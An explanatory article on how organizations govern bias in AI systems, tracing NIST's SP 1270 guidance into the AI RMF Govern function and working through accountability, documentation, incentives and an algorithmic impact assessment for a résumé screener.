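# Organizational governance, accountability and impact assessment for managing AI bias

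## NIST's 2022 guidance on AI bias and the framework that followed

Organizational governance of AI bias means the policies, rules and processes a company or public body uses to try to stop its AI systems from treating people unfairly, and to decide who is accountable when they do. Employers use these systems to sort job applications, lenders to judge borrowers, and hospitals to predict which patients will need more care. Governance deals with the people who choose to build a system, test it, buy it, object to it, or are promoted for releasing it, whereas engineers usually treat bias as a technical fault to fix with better data or an adjusted model.

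In March 2022 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, published *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Special Publication 1270, or SP 1270), by Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues. Its central claim is that organizations apply technical remedies to a problem that is only partly technical. The guidance is voluntary, and following it gives an organization no legal defense. Much of its advice on governance reappeared ten months later in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the agency is now rewriting on instructions from the White House.

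### From the 2021 draft to the final text

NIST began with a review of 313 articles, books and reports and a workshop in August 2020. In June 2021 it published a 30-page draft by Schwartz, Down and colleagues, *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, and took public comments until 10 September. The draft divides a product's life into three stages (pre-design, design and development, and deployment) and describes the biases likely to enter at each.

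The draft barely covers governance. Schwartz and colleagues observed that developers are likely to notice a biased model and withdraw it only in industries with "well-defined procedures and clear lines of accountability". They briefly described "cultural effective challenge", the practice of encouraging developers to question each other's modeling decisions, but left guidance on governance itself for later.

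The 86-page final text appeared on 15 March 2022, and small corrections followed nine days later. Only Reva Schwartz of NIST is listed as an author on both versions. Her co-authors on the final text were Apostol Vassilev, Kristen Greene and Lori Perine of NIST, and Andrew Burt and Patrick Hall of the law firm BNH.AI. Perine also held a post at the University of Maryland.

The new team added a legal section in response to public comments, a fourth stage of continuous testing and evaluation, a passage on impact assessments, and a section on governance (3.4). Seven of the governance section's nine footnotes cite documents from bank supervisors: a 2011 letter from the US Federal Reserve, a 2021 handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and a 2017 guideline from the Canadian bank supervisor. All three concern model risk management, the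 practice of controlling the harm that wrong or misused models can do. Hall probably influenced this choice of sources, since the draft's lines on effective challenge cite *Responsible Machine Learning*, a 2020 book that Hall wrote with Navdeep Gill and Benjamin Cox, and Hall was a co-author by the final version.

Model risk management comes from banking, where a bank that neglects it must answer to a supervisor. An employer that adopts SP 1270 voluntarily has no examiner checking how well it applies the guidance.

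### Three categories of bias

Schwartz and colleagues sort the causes of AI bias into three categories. One is systemic bias, which comes from ordinary institutional procedures that favor some groups over others, whether or not anyone involved is prejudiced. For example, an employer might score applicants on how far they live from work, because employees with long commutes tend to quit sooner. This puts people from certain neighborhoods at a disadvantage, even though the rule sounds sensible.

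Statistical and computational bias consists of systematic errors in the data or the model, such as those caused by training on an unrepresentative sample. The German broadcaster BR24 examined a hiring system that was supposed to infer personality from voice, gestures and facial expressions on video. Candidates scored higher when they wore glasses or had a bookshelf behind them. The model had apparently learned to rely on cues unrelated to the job.

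Human bias covers errors in people's thinking, including how they interpret a machine's output. Experts who use a scoring system may let it make a difficult judgment because a number looks objective, or may use the number to hide a prejudice they already hold. For example, a recruiter might reject every low scorer without opening the file.

The categories mix in practice, as a field test of job advertising shows. The advertisement promoted careers in science and engineering and was supposed to reach women, but over 20 percent more men than women saw it. The gap was widest between the ages of 25 and 54. An algorithm placed the advertisement wherever placement cost least, and advertisers pay more to reach women because women make more of the decisions about household purchases. Lambrecht, one of the researchers, argued that publishing the code would not have helped a regulator foresee the gap,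 because the code contained a rule for minimizing cost and nothing about gender.

The three categories lead to governance because data scientists cannot address every bias on their own. They can rebalance a training set, but a manager has to drop a hiring criterion, and changing how recruiters use a score takes supervision. Noticing how the advertising market prices ads shown to women takes someone with commercial knowledge and a reason to look. Schwartz and colleagues also reject the usual fallback of having a human check the machine's decisions. These reviewers seldom helped to build the system, bring biases of their own, and do not perform as policies assume without "significant procedural and cultural support". Schwartz and colleagues therefore claim that governance processes affect "nearly every aspect of managing AI bias".

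That reasoning makes a stronger case that governance is needed than that it works. Technical work leaves some causes of bias untouched, but this does not show that committees, records and named officers reach those causes. The governance section reports no study that measured bias in an organization before and after it adopted the measures. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty, writing that their proposals "show promise" and that none is a panacea.

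### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law uses narrower concepts than "bias". Disparate treatment means treating a person less favorably than others in a similar situation because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a policy or practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. The commuting rule above could produce disparate impact without disparate treatment.

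A common first check for disparate impact in employment is the four-fifths rule. Federal agencies generally regard it as evidence of adverse impact when one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If a screening tool passes 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio is 42/60, or 0.70, and the tool fails the check. Courts have also asked whether a gap is statistically significant, meaning too large to attribute to chance. As of 2022, the federal appeals courts disagreed on whether a plaintiff must also show that the gap is large enough to matter in practice.

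The two doctrines can conflict. Many techniques for reducing bias use data on race or sex to adjust a model, and that adjustment may itself count as disparate treatment. Schwartz and colleagues therefore warn that such techniques carry more legal risk in regulated fields such as consumer finance. Disability law also protects the individual, so a hiring test can score disabled applicants well on average and still unlawfully screen out one person who needed an accommodation. Comparing group averages will not reveal this. Engineers cannot settle these questions alone, which is one practical reason for written procedures that involve lawyers.

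Federal enforcement policy has also changed since 2022. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, though the order did not change the underlying statutes.

### The eight governance measures

Section 3.4.1 of SP 1270 has eight headings:

- Monitoring: the organization watches a released system's results across groups, because laboratory performance may not hold in use.
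- Recourse channels: users can report an error, appeal a decision or ask for a human.
- Policies and procedures: written rules fix roles, testing standards and legal review, so that teams do not measure bias in incompatible ways.
- Documentation: developers record how a model works and whom to contact about it.
- Accountability: a specific team, and often a specific executive, answers for bias.
- Culture and practice: people with authority question design decisions, and separate teams build, manage risk and audit.
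- Risk mitigation, risk tiering and incentive structures: managers expect incidents, give the riskiest systems most attention, and tie pay and promotion to reducing risk.
- Information sharing: teams tell each other about incidents so as not to repeat failed designs.

Some of these measures are harder to carry out than they look. To monitor outcomes by age or gender, an organization needs to know its users' age and gender, but privacy law may restrict collecting that data. Appeals depend on someone being able to explain the decision, which is difficult with complex models.

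Impact assessments and workforce diversity are also organizational measures, but the guidance covers them in section 3.3.2, under human factors. An impact assessment is a structured study of whom a system may harm and what the organization will do about it.

### The Govern function

NIST released the AI RMF, also for voluntary use, on 26 January 2023. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes the drafts, workshops and rounds of public comment that preceded the release. The framework covers every kind of AI risk and has four functions. Map identifies a system's context and risks, Measure assesses them, and Manage decides what to do about them. Govern covers the organization as a whole and supports the other three.

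Govern has six categories. Govern 1 covers policies and processes, from legal compliance to the retirement of old systems. Govern 2 covers accountability, training and the responsibility of executives. Govern 3 covers workforce diversity and the division of roles between people and AI systems. Govern 4 covers a culture that considers and communicates risk, Govern 5 covers feedback from people outside the development team, and Govern 6 covers software and data from third parties. The categories divide into 19 subcategories, and NIST's companion Playbook gives an explanation, suggested actions and further reading for each.

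The table matches the measures in SP 1270 to their nearest counterparts in Govern.

| Measure in SP 1270 | Govern subcategory | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1.5 | Similar wording |
| Recourse channels | 1.5, 5.1 | Similar wording, including the phrase "appeal and override" |
| Policies and procedures | 1.2 | The same nine policy topics in the same order |
| Documentation | 1.4 | Close wording; both cite the OCC handbook |
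| Accountability | 2.1, 2.3 | Both cite the Federal Reserve letter |
| Culture and practice | 4.1 | Near-identical wording; both cite the Federal Reserve letter and the Canadian guideline |
| Risk tiering | 1.3, 5.2 | Similar wording; both cite the Federal Reserve letter |
| Pay and promotion incentives | None | None |
| Information sharing | 4.3 | Both cite NIST guidance on sharing cyber-threat information |
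| Impact assessments (section 3.3.2) | 4.2 | Near-identical wording; both cite the 2019 bill H.R. 2231, the Algorithmic Accountability Act |
| Diverse teams (section 3.3.2) | 3.1 | Near-identical wording |

The link between SP 1270 and the Playbook is only partly documented. Schwartz and colleagues describe SP 1270 as one of a series of documents related to the AI RMF, so NIST planned a connection. However, the Playbook's Govern pages do not cite SP 1270 or list any authors. The documented overlap is in the reading lists. Both texts cite the bank supervisors and the 2019 bill, and the Playbook also cites two works that Hall co-wrote, including the 2020 book that appears in the 2021 draft.

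The remaining connections between the two texts are resemblances, some of them very close. Both texts say that "a traditional three-lines approach may be impractical for smaller organizations", and they define disparate impact in the same words. Such matches are not accidental, and the natural explanation is reuse of SP 1270 or of a shared earlier draft. The passages on monitoring match only loosely, and both could have come from general software practice.

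### What NIST dropped and what it added

The clearest omission from the Govern pages is SP 1270's recommendation to align pay and promotion with risk mitigation, so that the people who build, test and audit a system are "truly motivated" to do that work well. In the Govern pages, NIST suggests that organizations "incentivize" collaboration with legal and compliance staff, collaboration with nondiscrimination and human resources staff, and a "safety-first mindset". None of these suggestions mentions pay, promotion or bonuses. An organization could carry out every suggested action under Govern and still reward its developers only for speed.

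The Playbook softens other advice. Schwartz and colleagues write that a system's developers should not be the only people to draw up its impact assessment, because of confirmation bias and conflicts of interest. The Playbook says that an assessment "may" consider conflicts of interest or undue influence, though NIST partly makes up for this under Govern 2.1 by suggesting separate management for testing and development. Where SP 1270 asks for an executive who answers for bias, Govern 2.3 asks for one who answers for AI risk in general, including security failures and financial losses, so bias could easily become a lower priority.

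Despite these losses, the framework adds suggestions for a complete inventory of an organization's AI systems, protection for whistleblowers, a way for people to opt out, and procedures for retiring a system safely. Govern 6 may matter most to ordinary employers, because a company that buys its screening tool from a vendor cannot see how the tool was designed. Govern 6.1 at least prompts the company to ask about training data, limitations and testing before it relies on the product.

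### Diverse teams and the revision of the framework

SP 1270 calls it "a critical risk mitigant" to have people of varied experience, expertise and background train, test and deploy a system. This measure has since become politically disputed. Schwartz and colleagues argue that developers with similar demographic backgrounds make similar misjudgments and are poorly placed to notice them. They cite a Twitter exercise which found that the company's image-filtering AI disfavored people with white hair and memes in non-Latin scripts. They also caution that using the demographic traits of staff to locate problems in a company's development culture is not sufficient and may not be fair.

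The 2022 guidance discussed diversity in a passage on human factors, while the AI RMF put it at the start of one of the six Govern categories. Under Govern 3, organizations prioritize "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" in managing AI risk. Its first subcategory calls for a diverse team to inform decisions, with diversity covering disciplines, experience and expertise as well as demographics.

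In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), misinformation and climate change from the AI RMF. The plan's stated reasons are that government policy should not interfere with free speech and that the AI the government buys should reflect truth rather than "social engineering agendas". Those reasons concern what models produce, whereas Govern 3 concerns who works on them. The administration's case against DEI in the workplace comes from an executive order of January 2025, which holds that many DEI programs are unlawful preferences by race and sex and displace individual merit.

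Defenders of Govern 3 can answer that its purpose is finding errors. A mixed team may notice a failure that a uniform one would miss, and nothing in the subcategory calls for quotas or altered model outputs. NIST's references include a 2020 field experiment by Bo Cowgill and colleagues, in which about 400 engineers each built a model to predict people's performance in mathematics. Women and members of minorities did not write less biased code than the other engineers, but errors were correlated within demographic groups, so combining predictions across groups improved the results. The experiment supports the claim that members of the same group make similar misjudgments, but not the idea that an engineer from a disadvantaged group will produce a fairer system alone. Because it tested combined predictions, it also doesn't show whether a mixed team would get the same benefit in a meeting where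 a junior employee must persuade a senior one.

The plan's wording targets references to DEI, so a revision could keep the subcategory's call for varied disciplines and experience. That would still bring lawyers, social scientists and front-line users onto teams, but the subcategory would no longer cover whether a team includes people from the groups that a system is most likely to harm.

NIST accepts the plan as a directive. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, links to the plan as the "federal directive" behind its work on AI incidents ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term the agency now uses). In June 2026 NIST described version 1.0 of the framework as "being revised", and a month later the Playbook carried a similar notice above the unaltered text of Govern 3. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), its topic page on AI, last modified on 30 September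 2026, lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. By the end of November 2026, sixteen months after the instruction, NIST had not released a revised framework, and the January 2023 version, which refers to diversity, equity and inclusion, remained current.

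## Accountability, internal challenge, records and incentives

Suppose an employer has built a model that scores résumés and wants to launch it before the autumn hiring season. In tests it fails the four-fifths check with the same figures as the earlier screening tool, passing 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. One cause is a rule that marks applicants down for gaps in employment. Without that rule, the model would still pass 60 men but would pass 50 women, raising the ratio from 0.70 to 0.83. Retraining and retesting would delay the launch by six weeks.

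The accountability measures in SP 1270 are meant for decisions like this one. For accountability, internal challenge and incentives, Schwartz and colleagues rely on the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the Federal Reserve issued with letter SR 11-7. The bank guidance is much longer than the governance pages of SP 1270 and often explains how to carry out steps that SP 1270 only names.

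### The owner, the three lines and the challenger

Accountability starts with a named owner. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of a chief model risk officer, a post now common in large consumer finance companies. The owner needs the test results and an accurate account of what the model will do. An employer may call its tool "decision support" because a recruiter makes the final choice, but users can rely on such a tool so heavily that it does the same harm as one that decides alone. The owner then puts their name to a decision to launch, delay or refuse the model. Schwartz and colleagues expect staff to care about bias too, because their boss answers for it.

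Making someone accountable for bias fails if the employer picks the wrong person. Under the 2011 bank guidance, the business unit that uses a model is generally responsible for its risk, while separate control staff can restrict its use. A chief model risk officer normally belongs to the control staff. If that officer alone answers for bias, the head of recruiting benefits from launching a hiring model early, but the officer is blamed if its shortlists are skewed. Schwartz and colleagues warn against making one person solely accountable and want accountability written into the duties of every team involved, though each team may then leave the work to the others.

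Three separate teams then divide the work, an arrangement that banks call the three lines of defense. The first line builds the model and hands over its test results and documentation. The second manages risk by checking the model independently and then approving it, restricting it or sending it back. The third audits the other two. Auditors establish whether the second line's check took place on time, whether the reviewers were competent and objective, and whether the business respected any limits on the model's use, but they do not repeat the check.

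Exceptions are a weak point. The Federal Reserve and OCC let a bank's control staff temporarily waive normal validation, but wanted waivers to include deadlines and limits on the model's use. Without a deadline, the résumé model could launch in September on a promise to remove the employment-gap rule later, and still have the rule the next year.

The lines are also harder to separate when an employer buys the model, because the first line then works for the vendor. The 2011 advice to banks was to demand the vendor's test results and evidence of how it developed the product, and to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output) when the vendor kept the code secret. An employer could run this analysis by submitting pairs of résumés that are identical except that one has a two-year employment gap.

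Effective challenge is the step most likely to change the model. A reviewer asks why the model penalizes employment gaps, whether gaps predict anything about job performance, and what happens if the penalty is removed. The organization should then change the model or record its reason for keeping it. According to the 2011 guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have stronger incentives to challenge a model when they are separate from its developers and are paid in a way that rewards criticism. Their influence comes from formal authority, standing in the organization and support from senior managers.

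Competent staff are scarcer than companies tend to assume in their policies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on company practice, describes practitioners who ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to justify the model. A reviewer with no better training could not catch this. The employer cannot count on recruiters to object either. The Federal Reserve and OCC observed that users seldom challenge results that benefit them. A recruiter who gets a short list quickly has little reason to ask who is missing from it.

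The bank guidance also includes a practical test of influence, which is whether there is "a pattern of actual instances" in which validation led to changes in models or their use. SP 1270 requires experts with "authority and stature" but omits this test. An employer can apply it by counting the launches that reviewers altered, delayed or stopped in the past year. If the count is zero, the reviewers had no real power unless every model was sound.

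### Records and NIST's draft templates

A documentation template turns the written policy into fields that developers and testers must complete. For the résumé model, these might cover the training data, the reason for each scoring rule, pass rates by group, the reviewer's objections and the owner's decision. Schwartz and colleagues point out that a missing entry can reveal a skipped step. If nobody filled in the pass rates for women, probably nobody calculated them. Schwartz and colleagues also expect developers to take more care when their contact details appear on the document.

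This works only if the field is compulsory and someone with power over the launch reads it. If a developer fills in a template just before release, it records an after-the-fact justification rather than the reasoning that produced the model.

Two well-known formats for public documentation are the model card and the datasheet. A model card is a short summary of a model's purpose, testing and performance (ideally broken down by group). A datasheet describes who collected a dataset, how, and for what use. In July 2026 NIST published voluntary draft templates for similar documentation in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). NIST took comments until 16 September (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation*, 2026) and plans to offer the final text to a standards body as the basis for an international standard.

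The basic model template has eight main fields, and NIST requires only the one that identifies the model. It recommends the field on governance and leaves the other six optional, including training and evaluation. A document that only identified the résumé model would therefore conform. NIST also supplies a more detailed default version, or "profile", which recommends reporting evaluation results but leaves outside evaluation and performance figures broken down by group optional. The profile recommends an analysis of risks and impacts only where someone has publicly documented harm from the same model or a similar one.

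Such permissive templates cannot serve the purpose that Schwartz and colleagues had in mind, since an empty optional field is no sign that anyone skipped a step. Amironesei and Dunietz made the templates flexible because they must fit every kind of model and organization, and because they cover only what a company publishes, which will often be less detailed than its internal records. Anyone can also write a stricter profile. An industry association for recruiters, for example, could require pass rates by sex and race, and a blank field would then be a sign that someone had skipped a step.

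The draft's definition of a model is a harder problem to fix. It covers the architecture and the trained parameters but not the components around them. Those components may include the score below which the employer rejects an applicant and the screen on which a recruiter sees the ranking, both of which affect who gets an interview. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the Center, a US advocacy group, objected that many of the most serious risks arise from how components interact. Amironesei and Dunietz left whole systems to future work because they judged the practice of documenting them less mature. The Center replied that several research frameworks for system-level documentation already exist.

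### Pay, promotion and shared incidents

If the head of recruiting earns a bonus for launching by September, the six-week delay costs that person money and helps applicants they don't know. Schwartz and colleagues meant their advice on pay and promotion to offset this incentive in all three lines. To follow it, the employer has to choose a measure of good work, and that choice largely determines the kind of work it gets. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their validations and "the degree of critical, unbiased review", which takes judgment to assess. Counting completed reviews is easier, but it rewards reviewers for approving models quickly.

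NIST's 2026 draft brings pay back into its advice, but only for documentation work, for which Amironesei and Dunietz recommend recognition, mention in performance reviews and "associated compensation". These rewards could improve the records, but they give nobody a reason to act on them. For example, an engineer could be rewarded for documenting the employment-gap rule and still leave it in the model.

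The last step, after launch, is to record incidents where other teams can find them before they build something similar. Suppose a recruiter notices that the model keeps rejecting people who returned to work after caring for relatives. The recruiter's report should become such a record. Schwartz and colleagues want companies to accept in advance that incidents will happen, because staff who believe that a good system never fails have a reason to hide failures. Legal caution discourages keeping these records, since a written account of a biased model could help a rejected applicant who sues. Still, several recent studies in the review by Deng and colleagues found practitioners building internal databases of model failures and user-reported incidents.

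### The bank model in 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2. An OCC bulletin of the same date, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinded the handbook booklet that SP 1270 cites for documentation. US supervisors have therefore withdrawn both of the bank documents that NIST's governance section draws on.

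The agencies kept effective challenge in the 2026 guidance, and reviewers still need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing "to effect any change". The 2011 guidance made incentives one of the three conditions of effective challenge and recommended pay that supports it. The 2026 definition omits incentives, and the sections on validation and governance give no advice on pay. The new guidance mentions misaligned incentives only as an example of a conflict of interest, such as one between a model's developers and its validators.

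The revision is looser in other ways. In 2011 the agencies told banks to reject a model whose deficiencies were too severe to fix. The section on validation now refers instead to adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it. The agencies also accept that a bank may use a model before validation is complete if there is "an urgent business need", provided the bank pays more attention to the model's limitations and considers controls such as limits on use. Under similar wording, an employer could cite the autumn hiring season to justify using a hiring model before validation is complete.

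Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the new guidance, but they may still act on unlawful or unsafe practices. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate departure, because examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They exclude generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they consider both new and changing quickly. A conventional résumé-scoring model at a large bank could therefore fall within the guidance, but one built on a large language model would not. The agencies refer banks to their own risk management practices for excluded tools, and have promised to request information on banks' use of AI.

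SP 1270 borrowed a structure designed to protect the institution that runs the model. If a bank's model underestimates how many borrowers will default, the bank loses money. The Federal Reserve and OCC justified objective validation on the grounds that model risk is "ultimately borne by the bank as a whole". The 2026 revision of their guidance defines model risk more narrowly, as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" rather than the "adverse consequences" of the 2011 text.

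The résumé model mainly harms women who never get an interview. The employer also loses some good candidates, but it never learns how they would have performed, so the loss does not appear in its accounts. Similarly, a bank notices a loan that goes bad but not a reliable borrower it turned away. The Georgetown Center on Privacy & Technology (2021) cited a large study of mortgage approvals in which minority and low-income applicants had shorter credit histories on average. The models' predictions for these applicants were less precise and led to mistaken rejections more often. A bank could find such a model profitable and leave those errors uncorrected.

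The analogy partly holds, because bias can cost an employer money through lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity. But those costs come from outside the company, and they shrink when enforcement weakens, as it has for disparate impact at the federal level since 2025. The bank design can carry over if someone makes the employer pay for harm to applicants. Otherwise the second line protects the company against only a small loss.

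### What staff report from inside companies

A company can follow its policy on bias and still release the same product it would have released without one. For example, a team may complete every fairness review without any review ever changing a model. Sociologists use the term decoupling for policies like this, which staff carry out faithfully but which have little connection to their intended result. The term also covers policies that staff ignore in daily practice.

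Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, used this idea to study technology companies. They interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. Colleagues generally welcomed the ethics staff, but this did not bring them authority or resources. Work that might delay a product launch tended to go undone. Managers rewarded measurable gains, but the benefit of preventing harm was hard to measure. Frequent reorganizations disrupted the relationships and knowledge the staff relied on, which also makes it harder to share incidents. Raising concerns was personally risky, especially for people from marginalized backgrounds.

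The sample is small and probably skewed. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of nondisclosure agreements. Still, the barriers closely match the weak points of the résumé example. The same article cites a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80 percent had made at least some recommendations that clients did not implement. That figure counts auditors, so it does not mean that companies ignored 80 percent of recommendations.

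The broadest recent evidence is a review by Deng and colleagues of 161 studies of industry practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research. Until about 2022, individual advocates did much of the fairness work on their own initiative, and many developers had never tested a model for fairness. Studies since 2023 describe specialist roles, steering committees, mandatory checklists and regular fairness testing. In some, practitioners were building NIST's AI RMF into company procedures, and in a few cases good documentation counted toward individual performance targets, in line with SP 1270.

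Despite this, more than 120 of the 161 studies, from early research such as Rakova and colleagues' 2021 work through later studies, reported that companies often gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Regulation did not reliably solve the problem. A small group of studies in finance, human resources and healthcare found organizations that formally required fairness testing but rarely gave staff systematic support or assigned people with the expertise to do it. An employer in that position would have a policy on its résumé model but no staff who could calculate or explain the ratio of 0.70.

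These numbers describe the literature, not the share of companies with a problem. Interviews were the main method in 106 studies, with 27 participants on average, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. The research is therefore good evidence that companies have created more roles and procedures and that staff still feel overruled. But it is weak evidence on whether the products treat people better, because interviewers mostly asked employees about their work and did not measure how the systems affected applicants or borrowers.

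### The managerialization objection

In a comment of 10 September 2021 on NIST's draft, before NIST had written its governance section, the Georgetown Center on Privacy & Technology objected to the language of "managing" bias. It drew on legal scholar Ari Waldman's work on how companies comply with privacy law. Waldman uses "managerialization" for a process in which companies set up paper trails and checklists to control their own risk, and these gradually come to count as compliance even if they protect nobody. The Center predicted that AI vendors and their clients, helped by a new industry of consultants, would complete NIST's checklists and go on violating people's rights.

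The strict legal form of the objection does not yet apply to SP 1270, because following it gives a company no defense in court. A legislature or judge could change that by treating adherence to NIST guidance as proof of care. Inside a company, the same process can happen without a judge. Once the résumé model has a completed template, a signature from the second line and a clean audit, managers regard it as fair and stop asking about the women it rejects. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners already worry that documentation will become this kind of exercise.

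Effective challenge is the best response available within the bank model, because it can lead to a product being changed or abandoned. It can also become a documented meeting that has no effect on the product. The 2011 test guards against this better than anything in SP 1270, since a record of altered and refused launches is harder to fake than a record of reviews. Incentives help only if they also reward changing or stopping products. A bonus for finished documents would speed up managerialization. One tied to the gap in pass rates would at least direct attention to applicants, although staff could still look for the metric or grouping that makes the model look best.

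Neither measure addresses the Center's deeper complaint. The Center wanted NIST to ask early on what a system is for, and to treat rejecting a project outright as a normal outcome. It also contrasted managing bias with preventing it or giving the people affected legal recourse. A reviewer in the second line can get the employment-gap rule removed, but is unlikely to tell the employer that it should not rank people by machine at all. The reviewer and the auditors work for the employer, and the applicants have no part in the process.

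## How an algorithmic impact assessment works

The algorithmic impact assessment gives people outside the organization a better chance to influence a system before launch than any other measure in SP 1270, because the organization has to work out whom the system could harm and can then consult them. Schwartz and colleagues call the assessment a "forcing mechanism". An organization that must document a system's risks has to look for them first, and if the system later harms someone, investigators can see what the organization did to prevent it.

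A full assessment starts before launch, when the organization describes the system, consults the people it affects, estimates the harms, assigns a risk tier, tests the results and makes a decision. After launch, the organization monitors the system, handles appeals and repeats the assessment when something important changes.

### Purpose, affected people and harms

Suppose an employer receives 1,500 applications and wants a screener to choose which ones its recruiters read. The assessment should start with the problem, which is that the recruiters cannot read so many applications, and with other ways to solve it, such as temporary staff or a shorter application form. If the employer signs a contract before the assessment, it can no longer decide against a screener.

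The team then works out whom the screener could affect, including the recruiters who use it and the applicants harmed by its mistakes. Schwartz and colleagues describe an approach in which an organization lists the assumptions behind its system and compares them with what the affected groups expect. For example, the employer may assume that a steady work history shows reliability. Parents returning to work, or people who have had cancer treatment, could explain why this is often wrong if the employer consults them while it can still change the design.

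Estimates of harm depend partly on who decides what counts as harm. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues (2021) looked at impact assessment in other fields and argued that assessors construct "impacts" in order to measure and manage harm. An employer can measure a lower pass rate more easily than months of unemployment, or the discouragement of someone whom the same software rejects at ten companies. Metcalf and colleagues warned that organizations may settle on measures that suit them and are too far from what people experience. Every assessment has to choose some measures, and a pass rate at least exposes a gap that no single applicant could see, but this does not justify letting the employer choose the measures alone.

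### The risk formula

Organizations have a limited number of reviewers, so they sort systems into risk tiers and examine the riskiest most closely. NIST's Playbook gives the usual rule as risk ≈ impact × likelihood. Assessors estimate how bad a harm would be and how likely it is, multiply or otherwise combine the two, and place the result on a scale such as red, amber and green.

Multiplying likelihood by severity can hide harm to a small group. For example, two screeners might each process 10,000 applications. One delays a tenth of applicants by a week, a harm the assessors rate at 1, so its score is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The other wrongly rejects 20 people, a harm they rate at 50, so its score is 20/10,000 × 50 = 0.1. Both screeners therefore fall in the same tier.

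Suppose that all 20 wrongly rejected people come from a group of 40 applicants who use screen readers, software that reads text aloud for blind people. For that group, the likelihood is one half and the score is 25, which is 250 times the average. An employer can correct for this by scoring each group separately and using the highest score to set the tier. But it must first think of the group, which is another reason to consult people early.

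NIST's rule also doesn't specify whose losses assessors should rate. The Playbook lists financial, business and reputational risks alongside safety and wellbeing. A single score can therefore combine an applicant's lost job with the employer's bad publicity, and a screening tool that harms people without attracting publicity may look safe.

### Testing a résumé screener

The employer tries its screener on the 1,500 applications. The screener advances 400 of 1,000 applicants from group A (40 percent) and 140 of 500 from group B (28 percent). The ratio is 0.28/0.40, or 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule. The screener would have to advance 20 more people from group B to reach 0.80, or 60 more to match group A's rate.

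The employer should also check whether chance could explain the gap. Across both groups the screener advanced 540 of 1,500 applicants, or 36 percent. If both groups really had that same rate, the standard error of the gap, meaning its typical variation by chance, would be:

√(0.36 × 0.64 × (1/1,000 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.026

The observed gap of 0.12 is about 4.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about once in 200,000 trials. The employer can therefore be confident that the screener advances group B at a lower rate. It can be slightly less confident that the ratio falls below the legal threshold, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.60 to 0.82. With a tenth as many applicants and the same pass rates, the ratio would still be 0.70, but the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

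This arithmetic does not identify the cause. The screener may penalize employment gaps that are more common in group B, or the two groups may have applied for different jobs. The figures below add up to the same totals.

| Job | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Pass rate in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 300 of 600 | 30 of 60 | 50% |
| Accounting | 100 of 400 | 110 of 440 | 25% |
| Total | 400 of 1,000 | 140 of 500 | 40% and 28% |

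Here the screener treats the groups identically within each job, and group B does worse overall because most of its members applied for the job with the lower pass rate. The employer would need to find out why so few of them applied for the sales job, and could start by checking how it advertised that job.

The test also doesn't show whether high scorers do the job better. The employer can compare scores with the later performance of people it hired, but this comparison excludes everyone it turned away. A better check is to have recruiters interview a random sample of low scorers without seeing their scores.

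An employer also can't tell from the pass rates whether the screener unlawfully screens out an individual disabled applicant, so it has to look at individual cases and offer another way to apply.

Given these results, the employer should not launch the screener. It should first break the figures down by job. If the gap remains, the employer should remove suspect criteria one at a time and compare each version's pass rates and how well it predicts performance. If no version predicts performance, the employer should abandon the screener, because there is no benefit to weigh against the harm. If a version does predict performance but a gap persists, the employer and its lawyers have to decide whether the job requires the criterion causing the gap. The record should include the rejected versions as well as the chosen one, so that a later reviewer can see whether a fairer option was available.

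The federal basis for the 0.80 threshold may soon disappear. The threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. In June 2026, a Justice Department opinion concluded that the guidelines' approach to disparate impact conflicts with Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive portions of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, while leaving other agencies to apply them as they choose. No final rule had been reported by early December. Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal Title VII, and employers could still use the ratio as a warning sign.

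### Monitoring, recourse and reassessment

A screener that passes its tests may still fail later, when different people apply or the employer advertises different jobs. Schwartz and colleagues therefore want a second system to monitor the results and alert the right staff. If only 150 people apply each month, a 12-point gap will often be hard to distinguish from chance in a single month, so the employer should also test the accumulated data.

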